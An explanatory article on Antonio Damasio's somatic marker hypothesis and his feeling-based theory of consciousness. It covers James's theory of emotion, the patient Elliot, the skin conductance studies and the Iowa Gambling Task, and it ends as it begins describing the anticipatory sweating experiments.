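# Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis and his theory that consciousness begins in bodily feeling

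## Damasio and the terms his theories use

Antonio Damasio is a Portuguese neurologist and neuroscientist who has spent most of his career in the United States, studying how emotion contributes to reasoning and how bodies and brains produce consciousness. Born in Lisbon, he earned his medical degree there in 1969 and his doctorate in 1974. He moved to the University of Iowa in the mid-1970s and headed its neurology department from 1986 to 2005. Since then, he has directed the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California, according to his USC Dornsife faculty profile, *Antonio Damasio* (2026). His wife, the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio, has co-authored much of his work.

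Damasio is known mainly for two theories. According to the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body), when a person faces a choice like one that turned out well or badly before, some trace of the body state that accompanied the outcome returns. It makes an option seem good or bad, sometimes before the person has reasoned about it. Damasio developed the idea from patients. He told Manuela Lenzen, in *Feeling Our Emotions*, that he had begun with neurological injuries of every kind and then asked what was missing in someone who easily passes an intelligence test but cannot organise his own life. Such patients argued rationally but still took needless risks. Most had injuries to the front of the brain, and they lacked normal emotional reactions.

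The theory of consciousness came later and is more ambitious. Damasio holds that consciousness begins with feeling the state of one's own body, such as hunger, thirst, pain or well-being, and that sights, memories and thoughts become conscious by joining those feelings. He developed the two theories over seven books.

| Year | Book | What Damasio does in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | *Descartes' Error* | Presents the somatic marker hypothesis to general readers |
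| 1999 | *The Feeling of What Happens* | Sets out a theory of consciousness in layers |
| 2003 | *Looking for Spinoza* | Separates emotion from feeling in detail |
| 2010 | *Self Comes to Mind* | Grounds the self in "primordial feelings", the wordless sense of having a living body |
| 2018 | *The Strange Order of Things* | Distinguishes felt from unfelt regulation of life, and carries the argument on to human cultures |
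| 2021 | *Feeling and Knowing* | Condenses the theory into three stages: being, feeling and knowing |
| 2026 | *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness* | Makes feelings such as hunger and thirst the foundation of consciousness |

Asked in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) whether his account had changed, Damasio said that he had long linked consciousness to feeling. He said he now saw the mechanism more clearly and was more confident.

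### Thirst, fear and the words for them

Damasio gives several ordinary words narrow meanings, and one example can illustrate most of them. A woman is walking a long trail on a hot afternoon. As she sweats, she loses water and the salts in her blood become more concentrated.

A living body has to keep its water, temperature, acidity and nutrients within the range in which it can survive. This regulation is called *homeostasis*. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, describe a small structure called the subfornical organ, which lacks the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood. In the walker, cells there respond to the blood's salt level and signal the hypothalamus, a regulating centre at the base of the brain, which adjusts the kidneys so that they hold back water. Her mouth also goes dry. None of this requires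 her to feel anything, and much of homeostasis, including most hormonal activity, never reaches awareness.

Then she gets thirsty. Thirst is a *feeling*, the mental experience of a body state. Damasio groups it with hunger, pain, breathlessness and well-being as *homeostatic feelings*. Her kidneys can slow the loss of water but cannot replace it. In Damasio's view, feeling is useful because it makes the whole creature attend to its condition and act on the world outside, and helps it learn which circumstances caused the trouble.

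Her thirst depends on *interoception*, the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior, from blood chemistry to the stretch of the gut. *Exteroception* is the sensing of the outside world by sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, and through it she perceives the trail, the heat haze and the weight of the pack. In *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, Damasio and Damasio also mention proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement. In everyday English, people "feel" the bark of a tree and "feel" that it is going to rain, but Damasio's term "feeling" covers neither touch nor hunches. Seeing the trail is not a feeling either, though something she sees may cause one.

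That happens when she takes out her bottle and finds it empty. Her heart speeds up, adrenaline and cortisol enter her blood, her palms sweat, and her attention narrows to water. Damasio calls this coordinated set of changes an *emotion*, in this case fear, and she may not have noticed it yet. When she experiences these changes in her body, she has a *feeling* of fear. Vršič (2023), in *Body in Mind*, describes emotions as public and feelings as private. A companion could see the emotion in the walker's face and a researcher could measure it in her sweat, but only she has the feeling. The distinction is easy to miss because everyday speech uses the word "fear" for both.

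Damasio distinguishes several kinds of emotion. *Conscious experience and emotion*, a 2026 paper that proposes a different theory, based on attention, lists them as background emotions such as calm or tension; primary emotions such as fear and disgust, which are largely innate and automatic; and secondary emotions such as embarrassment and pride, which depend on learning and culture. When he uses his terms more strictly, Damasio also separates emotions from drives, the bodily push behind thirst or hunger. Other scientists use the terms differently. According to Vršič, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would reserve the word "emotion" for subjective experience, which Damasio calls feeling, and would speak of "survival circuits" in animals.

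In *Looking for Spinoza*, Damasio defined feeling as the perception of a body state together with a certain way of thinking and thoughts on matching themes. The walker's fear therefore includes the bad endings she now imagines as well as her perception of her racing heart. Damasio did not think such thoughts were enough for a feeling. He wrote that without the body, nobody should say "I feel happy", only "I think happy".

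The *valence* of a feeling is its good or bad quality, such as the unpleasantness of thirst or the pleasure of drinking when thirsty. Damasio ties valence to homeostasis, since a body state is always better or worse for the organism. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, which builds on his work, describes pleasant feelings as registering improving chances of survival and reproduction, and unpleasant ones as registering worsening chances. This generalisation is loose, since people can enjoy harmful things such as cigarettes. Damasio allows for such cases by saying that learning can attach value to things that do the body no good, including money and drugs. Both his theories need valence, because a somatic marker without it could not steer a choice, and a feeling without it would give a thirsty person no reason to look for water.

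### What Damasio takes from William James

Damasio's order of events, with the body first and the feeling after it, comes from the American philosopher and psychologist William James, who published "What Is an Emotion?" in 1884. James wrote that "we feel sorry because we cry." On his account, seeing the empty bottle makes the walker's heart race, and her feeling of the racing heart and the other bodily changes *is* the fear. The common-sense view is that she feels afraid first and the fear makes her heart race.

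James's best argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine a strong emotion and then take away every bodily sensation that goes with it. He thought that only a cool judgement would remain, that there is danger and that it would be sensible to act. The Open University's course notes add his claim that nobody ever has an emotion without feeling some bodily change. Both points rest on introspection, and leading physiologists, including Charles Sherrington and Walter Cannon, heavily criticised the theory.

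Damasio keeps James's sequence and his central claim that feeling an emotion means perceiving a change in the body. But James used "emotion" for the perception, while Damasio uses it for the bodily changes themselves, so the sentence "an emotion is the perception of a bodily change" is true in James's terms and false in Damasio's.

Damasio also thinks that James gave too little weight to the evaluation that comes before the body reacts. An empty water bottle alarms a walker who is four hours from the road but not one who can see the car park. The brain has to link the sight of the bottle to what it means for that person in that situation, and it learns much of this from experience. The somatic marker hypothesis is largely a proposal about how the brain makes this link.

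Damasio's other amendment is the *as-if body loop*. He says the brain can sometimes produce the pattern of a body state without the body going through the change, as when someone imagines an upsetting scene. This saves time and energy. It also weakens the doctrine a good deal, because a feeling no longer needs a bodily change at that moment, only the brain's representation of one.

James also anticipated Damasio's later work. He wrote that every part of the body contributes its dim or sharp feeling to the "sense of personality" that each of us carries. A century later, Damasio based a theory of consciousness on a similar idea.

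### Three things people mean by "conscious"

A doctor who asks whether a patient is conscious may only want to know whether he is awake. A philosopher usually means that the patient has experiences, or that there is "something it is like" to be him, a phrase of Thomas Nagel's that Lewis (2026) quotes in *The View From Inside*. In ordinary talk, "a conscious being" often means one that reflects on itself, knows its own past and can say "I".

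Wakefulness, experience and self-reflection do not always occur together. Dreamers have experiences while asleep. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking, yet show no sign of experience. The walker can be very thirsty for an hour without thinking about herself as a person. If she then thinks that she has always been careless about packing, she is reflecting on herself.

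Damasio uses "consciousness" to mean having experiences that belong to someone. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, define it as a principal means by which a living organism experiences the state of operations inside its body, which they say gives the organism a subjective perspective on itself and its surroundings. Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of Damasio's 2021 book, finds the same two elements there. The contents of a conscious mind are felt, and they have a single point of view, that of the organism whose mind it is. Without consciousness, Damasio writes, images would still flow, but they would be "unconnected to us as singular individuals", so he uses "mind" more broadly than "consciousness". It is hard to say whether images that belonged to nobody would be like anything for anybody, and a reader who has Nagel's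 sense of consciousness in mind may suspect that Damasio's definition leaves that question unanswered.

Damasio's phrasing can also suggest self-reflection, as when he told Nautilus that consciousness is about "knowing that you are an individual". He cannot mean that consciousness requires knowing one's life story, since in the same conversation he counted all mammals, all birds and fish as conscious. He means knowledge that comes with the feeling itself. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes his latest book as saying that simple feelings "unequivocally point to an owner". A thirsty walker does not first detect some thirst and then work out whose it is. In Singer and Damasio's scheme, reflection and language are further components of the conscious mind that build on this knowledge. A self with a past and a future belongs to what Damasio in 1999 called extended consciousness.

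Damasio also distinguishes wakefulness from feeling, though he links the two closely. In his 2010 account, primordial feelings occur continuously whenever a person is awake.

Damasio's older and more recent writings contradict each other on whether all feelings are conscious. In *The Feeling of What Happens* he argued that some are not, since people suddenly realise that they are anxious when the anxiety clearly began some time before. He therefore distinguished having a feeling from knowing it, and knowing it from reflecting on it. In 2021 he wrote that "all feelings are conscious", and Singer and Damasio call homeostatic feelings "spontaneously conscious". Lundh found this confusing and attributed it to the fluidity of the word "feeling", but the change also seems to affect what the theory has to explain. If some feelings are unconscious, the theory needs an extra ingredient that makes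 the others conscious, whereas if every feeling is conscious from the start, it has to explain consciousness entirely through the earlier step from a state of the body to a feeling of it. The later usage applies to the current theory.

### The parts of the brain

Signals from the body's interior reach the brain through the spinal cord and the vagus nerve, which connects the heart, lungs and gut with the brainstem, the stalk between the spinal cord and the rest of the brain. The *upper brainstem* contains clusters of neurons, such as the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal gray, that combine signals from different organs into a map of the whole body. The *thalamus*, a pair of egg-shaped masses near the centre of the brain, passes most of these signals on to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They arrive mainly in the *insula*, a patch of cortex hidden in the deep groove at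 the side of the brain. The back of the insula receives them and sends them on to the front, which exchanges signals with regions involved in memory, language and reasoning.

Two other regions trigger emotions. The *amygdala* lies deep in the temporal lobe, roughly level with the ear, and plays a key part in learned fear. Vršič calls its popular title of "seat of emotions" a gross oversimplification. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, or *vmPFC*, is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. Damasio's group found that people with damage there fail to produce fitting emotions, such as guilt or embarrassment, in social situations. Both regions alter the body indirectly, through the hypothalamus, which releases hormones, and through nuclei in the brainstem. The brainstem therefore helps to produce the bodily changes in the walker's fear and then maps the result.

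The somatic marker hypothesis mainly involves the vmPFC and the amygdala. The theory of consciousness centers on the upper brainstem, a position that puts Damasio at odds with most of his colleagues. His friend Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, repeatedly told him that consciousness, as our most distinguished capability, had to come from the most distinguished part of our biology, the cerebral cortex. Damasio responded in the Nautilus interview that large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, while injuries to the brainstem abolish it. If he is right about the patients, the brainstem is necessary for consciousness, but showing that feeling arises there would take further evidence.

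## How a somatic marker is supposed to guide a decision

The hypothesis began with a patient whom Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* and who appears in research papers as EVR. He had a wife, children and a job with a business firm. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), who reviewed studies of vmPFC damage, describe him as prudent and responsible both privately and at work. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour the size of a small orange, which was pressing both frontal lobes upwards. The surgeons also had to remove the frontal tissue it had damaged. Scans later showed that he had lost the vmPFC on both sides, with further losses on the right.

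After Elliot recovered, he spoke and moved as well as before. But when his work required him to sort a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or an afternoon wondering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His firm dismissed him. He started businesses, ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable partner, and lost all his savings when their venture went bankrupt. His marriage ended, and so did a second one. Officials refused him disability payments because several professionals had found his mental faculties intact.

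Elliot passed even the tests that are sensitive to frontal damage, which Damasio had expected him to fail. His IQ was in the superior range. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning, and many patients with frontal damage get stuck on the old rule. Elliot had no trouble switching. He also made sensible estimates from limited knowledge, such as how many giraffes there are in New York City, and his personality test results were normal.

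Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver tested whether Elliot had forgotten how people behave, using five tasks that he and Damasio published in 1991. Elliot had to suggest ways for someone who has broken a spouse's flower pot to keep the spouse from getting angry. He also had to say what might follow when a bank teller hands over too much money, explain how a newcomer to a neighbourhood could have made friends, pick what would most likely happen next in a cartoon, and argue whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He did better than healthy people on the bank teller task and as well as they did on the other four. At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

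Damasio concluded that Elliot's decision-making failed late in the process, at the point of choosing. Of Saver's tasks, only the moral dilemma had required Elliot to settle on an answer. In life, other people also respond to each choice, which changes the situation and calls for another choice. None of Saver's tasks included such responses.

The claim that such patients keep their social knowledge may be too generous, though, since Saver's tasks relied mostly on words. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports a test of reading emotion from nonverbal expression, given to 20 patients with vmPFC damage, nine with damage higher up on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the vmPFC patients did worse than the healthy group. Someone who misses the unease on a business partner's face lacks information, and could choose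 badly even if his own emotions were working perfectly. This gives a rival explanation for some of these patients' trouble, though it does not show that Elliot had the same difficulty.

Elliot's calm struck Damasio. Elliot told the story of his ruin like a spectator, and Damasio felt that he suffered more from hearing it than Elliot did from telling it. Elliot also said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio summed up the condition as "to know but not to feel". By 1994 his group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, and all twelve made poor decisions and showed flat emotion.

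Patients with vmPFC damage show less emotion in general, but they tend to react more angrily than other people when an outcome frustrates them and are more prone to aggressive outbursts, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies. Elliot himself had rare, brief flashes of anger. The damage seems to reduce some emotional responses and weaken control over others.

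### Disturbing pictures and dry palms

If Elliot's emotions had faded, measurements of his body should show it, so Damasio's group measured sweating. When a person has an emotion, the autonomic nervous system, which controls the organs and glands without deliberate effort, makes the sweat glands release slightly more fluid, usually too little to notice. The skin then conducts electricity better, and a pair of electrodes can detect this change, which psychologists call a skin conductance response.

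Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) applied this measure to patients like Elliot in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*. "Sociopathic" here refers to ruinous social conduct that begins with the injury, and Damasio stresses that his patients are rarely violent. Damasio (1996) describes the three groups in these experiments in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*: healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides who had become bad at decisions in their own lives.

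The experimenters first checked that everyone could produce the response, using sudden loud noises and deep breaths, which trigger it in almost anybody. All three groups responded normally. Each person then sat silently, wired to the recorder, and watched hundreds of slides. Most showed bland scenery or abstract patterns, but at random intervals a disturbing picture appeared, such as a mutilated body. The healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere in the brain sweated at the disturbing pictures and hardly at all at the bland ones. The vmPFC patients' recordings stayed flat throughout. Damasio's group got the same result with other pictures and other people, and when they retested the same people on another day.

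The patients had been paying attention. Afterwards they could describe the pictures, name the fear or sadness in them, and say how early or late a picture had appeared in the series. One volunteered that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but that they had not.

This is good evidence that vmPFC damage can reduce the bodily response to a picture's meaning without impairing the sweat response itself. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because the participants made none. The experimenters also chose vmPFC patients who were known to make bad decisions, so the results could not show whether someone with the same damage but sound judgement would have sweated normally. Finally, sweating increases in response to both horrific and erotic pictures, whereas a somatic marker has to distinguish good from bad.

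### Phineas Gage

Damasio presents Elliot as the modern counterpart of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 Gage was setting an explosive charge when the blast drove an iron rod up through his head and out at the top. He survived, but in the usual story he changed from a responsible man into a foul-mouthed drifter who could not keep a job. In a modern reconstruction of the rod's path, Hanna Damasio and her colleagues placed the centre of the damage in the vmPFC.

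The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who published a study of Gage's case in 2000, objected that the historical record does not support the usual story. Loring and Meador quote the local newspaper, which reported that on the day after the accident Gage was "in full possession of his reason, and free from pain". A report made so soon cannot rule out later changes, but it shows how little the first witnesses saw. Damasio's retelling includes dialogue that he says he imagined, and he admits that the record leaves Gage's emotions uncertain. Since the hypothesis depends on a link between lost emotion and bad choices, Gage's case can do little more than illustrate it, and the argument has to rest on patients whom doctors have tested.

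### From a situation to a mark

Damasio's explanation of these patients rests on a theory of how healthy people make decisions. His 1996 paper sets out what the vmPFC does when a healthy person faces a choice, and an invented case can show the steps.

Six years ago a shopkeeper put her savings into a restaurant that a charming acquaintance was opening. He showed her no accounts. The restaurant closed within a year, and she spent that winter with a knot in her stomach. Now an old friend offers her a share in a boatyard. He promises a return of 30 per cent a year, has no accounts to show her, and wants an answer by Friday.

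In Damasio's account, different parts of the brain hold different parts of her memory of the winter after the restaurant closed. Wide networks across the cortex hold facts such as the man's face, the missing accounts and the sum she lost. The vmPFC holds the connection between this *type* of situation and a *type* of body state, in her case a knot in the stomach. Her brain doesn't need to store the knot itself, because it can produce one again. Damasio calls such records "dispositional", meaning that they can set off activity elsewhere that reconstructs the restaurant and the feeling, but contain no picture or copy of either.

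The friend's offer resembles the earlier one closely enough to activate the old records. Facts come back as images, which for Damasio include sounds and words as well as pictures. She sees the empty restaurant, and she imagines the boatyard thriving, the boatyard bankrupt, and her friend's face if she refuses. At almost the same moment, some of these images activate the connection in her vmPFC. The vmPFC then signals the regions that trigger emotions, such as the amygdala, and those regions begin to recreate something like her body state that winter.

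A somatic marker can arise by two routes. In the *body loop*, signals travel down through the hypothalamus and brainstem and change the body, for example by tightening a person's stomach. Nerves and blood chemistry report the change back to the insula and the neighbouring regions that map the body, which Damasio calls the somatosensory cortices. In the *as-if body loop*, the vmPFC and amygdala signal these mapping regions directly, and they take on the pattern that a tight stomach would have caused, although the stomach has not changed. Damasio concedes that the imitation cannot match the real pattern exactly, but he thinks it is close enough to influence a decision.

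By either route, an image of her signing the cheque and a pattern representing an unpleasant body state are now active together in her brain. Damasio's central claim is that this pairing *marks* the image as bad. If the image of a thriving boatyard called up a pleasant state, the pairing would mark that image as good.

She may or may not become aware of the marker. An *overt* marker is a conscious feeling, which works as an alarm when unpleasant and as an incentive when pleasant. A *covert* marker biases her towards or away from an option without her noticing, perhaps because her attention is elsewhere. Damasio thinks that covert markers are the source of what people call intuition. Either loop can produce either kind of marker.

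| | Overt: she notices | Covert: she does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Body loop | Her stomach tightens, and she feels it as a warning about the boatyard | Her stomach tightens while she is busy with a customer, and she keeps putting off the call to her friend |
| As-if body loop | She has a sinking feeling, though her stomach has hardly changed | Her stomach does not change and she feels nothing, but the idea of investing loses its pull |

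Damasio describes another covert route, in which an emotion activates clusters of neurons that release dopamine and similar chemicals across the brain. These chemicals can speed up, slow down or redirect thinking. Damasio calls this kind of marker "somatic" because the chemical release is part of the emotional response. The name seems a poor fit, since the marker need not involve the body or the brain's maps of it.

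### Why the detour through the body?

If the vmPFC already has the information that offers like this one end badly, it could discourage the choice without involving the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which defends Edmund Rolls's rival theory of emotion, makes this objection. It argues that once the brain has worked out from past rewards and punishments whether to act, sending the result to the body and then trying to measure the body's response would be inefficient and noisy.

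Damasio gives an evolutionary explanation for why bodily feeling would guide decisions. Long before anyone made financial choices, brains had a mechanism for choosing between what helped survival and what threatened it, which worked through pain, pleasure and the regulation of the body. Evolution tends to reuse what works, and social and financial choices also end in reward or punishment, so he thinks it plausible that the old mechanism came to serve them too. This explains how such an indirect way of making decisions could have evolved, but it is not evidence that it did.

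The as-if loop is his other answer, and he relies on it heavily. He believes that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's childhood, and that adults mostly use the as-if loop. In 1994 he left open how much people use each loop, and thought the balance probably varied with the person and the topic. Two years later, the Cambridge psychologist B. J. Everitt asked him whether interfering with the body's responses would change people's choices. Damasio replied that in the more usual as-if mode such interference ought to have "relatively little impact".

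That reply makes the hypothesis harder to refute. An experimenter who blocked the shopkeeper's bodily reaction and found her choice unchanged would have shown only that she was using the as-if loop. Damasio cannot, however, give up the role of the brain's body maps. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* points out that the hypothesis would vanish without it, and suggests testing patients with damage to the somatosensory cortex. Damasio reports that damage there on the right side can impair decisions. But these patients also have major paralysis and disturbed sensation, so their poor choices are harder to interpret than Elliot's.

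### A shorter list

According to Damasio, markers mainly reduce the number of options before the shopkeeper starts to deliberate. He says they "do not deliberate for us", so she still has to make the decision.

Damasio contrasts this with what he calls the "high-reason" view, in which a good decision is a calculation free of emotion. For each option, she would list the possible outcomes, estimate the probability and value of each, multiply the two, and add up the results. She would then choose the option with the highest total. Suppose she has six options, from investing everything to refusing outright, with four possible outcomes each, and considers how things would stand after a month, a year and ten years. She then has 72 values to estimate, each with its own probability. She also has to compare money with friendship on a single scale. People can hold only a few items in mind at once,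 so he thinks she would lose track, take far too long, or give up.

With markers, the thought of handing over all her savings immediately produces an unpleasant state, and she drops the option or at least examines it much more carefully. Perhaps two options remain, such as lending a small sum or asking to see the accounts first, and she can use ordinary logic to compare them. Damasio illustrates this screening with an image from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who compared an inventor to an examiner who questions only the candidates who have passed an earlier exam.

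Markers also affect how long she keeps a thought in mind. Damasio suggests that a strong body state boosts attention and working memory, the ability to hold information for some seconds and use it. The image of the bankrupt boatyard would stay with her long enough to compete with the promise of 30 per cent. A pleasant marker can likewise keep a distant benefit in mind. Damasio uses this to explain why people put up with surgery or years of medical school. The thought of the eventual result feels good now and counteracts the immediate unpleasantness.

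A marker can still lead to a bad decision, because its reliability depends on the experience and upbringing that formed it. Her marker comes from one bad restaurant, and the boatyard may be sound. Damasio's own example is the fear of flying. The image of a plane crash is so terrible that many people feel safer in a car, although driving between the same two cities is far more dangerous.

### A patient on an icy road

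Without markers, Damasio says, options become "virtually equalized". The shopkeeper would still remember that the restaurant had failed and be able to explain why the boatyard was similar, but no option would feel any worse than another. She would have to reason through all of them or pick one on impulse.

One of Damasio's patients with vmPFC damage showed its good and bad effects on consecutive days. On the first day, he drove to the laboratory in freezing rain. A woman ahead of him hit a patch of ice, panicked, braked and skidded into a ditch. He then drove calmly across the same patch, following the correct procedure. Most drivers would have had to fight the urge to brake. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient spent almost half an hour weighing each date against his other engagements, the likely weather and other considerations. When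 Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and put away his appointment book.

The story shows why it is hard to pin down what the hypothesis predicts. Damasio explains such patients' good results on laboratory tests by saying that losing markers should do no harm where a type of choice has little emotional history. Choosing between two dates in the same month seems to be that type of choice. He explains the patient's long deliberation by saying that a healthy person would have felt the waste of time and been embarrassed at keeping everyone waiting. This may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. Endless deliberation and reckless impulse also both count as signs of a missing marker. Elliot showed both, when he spent an afternoon on a filing system and when he put his savings into a bad scheme. A theory that predicts opposite kinds of failure is hard to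 refute unless it also specifies when each will occur.

Other predictions are more definite. Damasio holds that a loud bang triggers a bodily response by a route that bypasses the cortex, so vmPFC patients should still jump at a noise but not react to the meaning of a scene. The picture study found this pattern. The patients should also fail to react before a risky choice, even when they react normally to its result. Damasio's group tested this by recording skin conductance while people played a card game that his colleague Antoine Bechara had designed to measure decision-making under lifelike conditions.

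### Four claims that can fail separately

The somatic marker hypothesis combines four claims that people often accept or reject together, though evidence for one may not support the others. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence's critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), found reasonable support for the brain regions Damasio proposed but much less for the role he gave to bodily signals.

**Emotion helps people decide.** The most direct support comes from Elliot and the other patients, who lost emotion and judgement together. But one injury can destroy two unrelated abilities that depend on neighbouring brain areas. Although Damasio suspected that the loss of emotion was not "an innocent bystander", studying more patients with the same injury cannot confirm this. A test has to change emotion without changing anything else that matters to the choice. The claim could be true even if all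 the others were false, for instance if emotions influenced choices through value judgements that did not involve the body.

Damasio proposed that the vmPFC stores the connections between situations and body states, but the region might do a different job that is just as necessary for good choices. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop suggested to him that it might help people abandon a response that used to be rewarded. Damasio granted that this was conceivable but thought it could not explain why patients with vmPFC damage carried on after they had realised that they were losing. He also reported that most of these patients could still learn simple conditioned responses, so the vmPFC cannot store every association between a signal and a bodily reaction.

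The bodily signal can be a change in the body itself (the body loop) or activity in the brain's maps of the body without such a change (the as-if loop). Interrupting the nerves between body and brain tests the body loop, but only damage to the mapping regions, or interference with them, can test the as-if loop.

**The signal can act before the person is aware of it.** Someone may instead react bodily to a bad option because she has already judged it to be bad, so that the reaction results from her reasoning and doesn't guide it. Damasio considered this possibility and thought it less plausible. To settle the question, an experimenter has to measure the bodily response and find out what the person knows at the same moment. This is difficult because people may know more than they report when asked a vague question.

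## The Iowa Gambling Task and the original findings

To test these claims, Damasio's group needed a task in which people made repeated choices and experienced the results, while experimenters recorded their bodily responses and asked them what they knew. Antoine Bechara's card game, which psychologists now call the *Iowa Gambling Task*, met those needs. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced it in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994).

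### The rules and the sums

A player sits in front of four decks of cards, A, B, C and D, which look the same. The experimenter lends her $2,000 in imitation banknotes and asks her to make as much profit as she can. She turns over one card at a time, choosing from any deck each time. Every card wins her some money, but some also carry a penalty, and she learns the amounts only after turning the card. The game ends after 100 cards, which she does not know in advance.

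The experimenter has fixed the order of the cards beforehand. Over ten cards, the decks work out as follows.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Total won | Total lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 each | $1,000 | $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 each | $500 | $250 | Gains $250 |
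| D | $50 | One, of $250 | $500 | $250 | Gains $250 |

On average, a card from A or B costs the player $25 and a card from C or D earns her $25. If she spread her choices evenly over the four decks, she would finish about where she started. Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card. Deck B is especially tempting because she can win $100 several times in a row before a single penalty takes back more than she won from it.

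Bechara wanted a game in which players could not calculate the best choice, because people usually can't in life either. To check that they couldn't, his group asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties as they played. None could say how much each deck gained or lost overall. They might still have known which decks were worse, and later experimenters examined that possibility more closely.

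Dunn and colleagues report that the standard instructions also contain a hint, because the experimenter tells players that some decks are worse than others and that they need to avoid the worst ones to do well. Singh (2013), in *A potential role of reward and punishment*, describes two studies from 2006 in which healthy people played poorly without this hint. Singh then tried four sets of instructions on 320 healthy students, using a version of the game with larger long-term differences between the decks. The usual score is the number of cards from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones. Students who had the standard instructions averaged about minus 3, so they chose slightly more bad cards than good ones, while students told only to avoid losses averaged about plus 10. These results matter because the Iowa studies compare patients with healthy people, who do not always play well.

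### Elliot plays the game

In the 1994 experiment, Bechara's group compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had vmPFC damage (four men, including Elliot, and two women). The healthy players tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and then gradually moved to C and D. The patients started in the same way and took several cards from the good decks, but they soon returned to A and B. Over the whole game, they drew more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones. After a large penalty they avoided that deck for a few turns, as the healthy players did, but then went back to it.

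Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had memory problems, played as well as the healthy group. Elliot played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later, but never improved. Five healthy people who repeated the game got better at it.

The task was the first laboratory test to detect the trouble Elliot had in daily life, which IQ tests had missed. The result also suggests that damage to the vmPFC in particular causes this trouble, since other brain damage did not produce it. The experimenters did not measure bodily signals, so the result is not evidence about them.

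The comparison had two weaknesses. As in the picture study, the researchers had selected patients already known for making bad decisions. The patients, aged 43 to 84, were also older than many of the healthy players, who were 20 to 79. Age made no significant difference within either group, but the Iowa laboratory later found that people over 64 did worse on average than younger adults, with some playing very well and others very badly. One or two very poor players could noticeably lower the average of a group of six.

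### Greed, indifference to loss or short-sightedness

Bechara's group considered three possible reasons the patients kept returning to decks that lost them money. The patients might be so attracted by rewards that penalties did not deter them. They might not care about penalties. Or they might respond to immediate outcomes, good or bad, and neglect later ones.

All three would make a person choose A and B, so the original game could not distinguish between them. The group therefore reversed it, so that every card costs the player money and some cards also bring a gain. The good decks charge more per card but pay back more than they charge in the long run. For example, a good deck might charge $100 a card and pay back $1,250 over ten cards. The bad decks charge less per card but pay back too little to cover the cost.

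A patient who craved rewards would now choose the decks with the large gains and win. A patient who was indifferent to losses would also win, because the higher charge would not deter him. Only a patient who responded to immediate results would choose the decks with the low charge and lose. Bechara, Tranel and Damasio (2000) reported in *Characterization of the decision-making deficit of patients with ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions* that the vmPFC patients did badly in this game too. According to the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the healthy players learned to prefer the good decks, while the patients chose much as they had in the original game.

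In a second variation, the experimenters made the bad decks steadily worse, either by raising the later penalties or by cutting the later rewards. The patients still played worse than healthy people. The experimenters called the patients' condition "myopia for the future".

These results are good evidence against the simplest versions of the first two explanations. They are weaker evidence for somatic markers because, as Dunn and colleagues point out, the 2000 paper did not report skin conductance before the choices in the reversed game. The term "myopia" describes what the patients do without explaining why.

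In 1994 the group had suggested two explanations. The patients might be able to imagine a future loss but not hold it in working memory long enough to act on it, or they might hold it in mind but with nothing marking it as bad. The second explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis, and early recordings led the group to favour it, or a combination of the two.

Bechara and his colleagues tested the role of working memory in 1998 with 21 healthy people, nine patients with vmPFC damage, and ten with damage to the *dorsolateral* prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. In one memory test, four cards appeared on a screen for two seconds, two of them face up. The cards then disappeared for up to a minute while the person read meaningless sentences aloud. When they came back face down, the person had to pick the two that had been face up.

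All nine vmPFC patients did badly at the gambling task, but four of them had normal working memory. The other five, who also did badly on the working memory tests, had damage that reached further back. Patients with damage to the right dorsolateral cortex did badly on the memory tests but scored in the low normal range on the gambling task. Poor working memory therefore cannot fully explain poor gambling, although the clearest evidence comes from four people.

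### Sweating before the choice

If markers steer choices, a player's body should react when she thinks of taking a card from a bad deck, before she turns it over. In 1996 Bechara's group looked for this reaction in seven patients with vmPFC damage and 12 healthy people. They slowed the game so that the skin could return to rest between cards, and measured sweating in the few seconds before and after each card. A rise in sweating before the choice is called an *anticipatory skin conductance response*.

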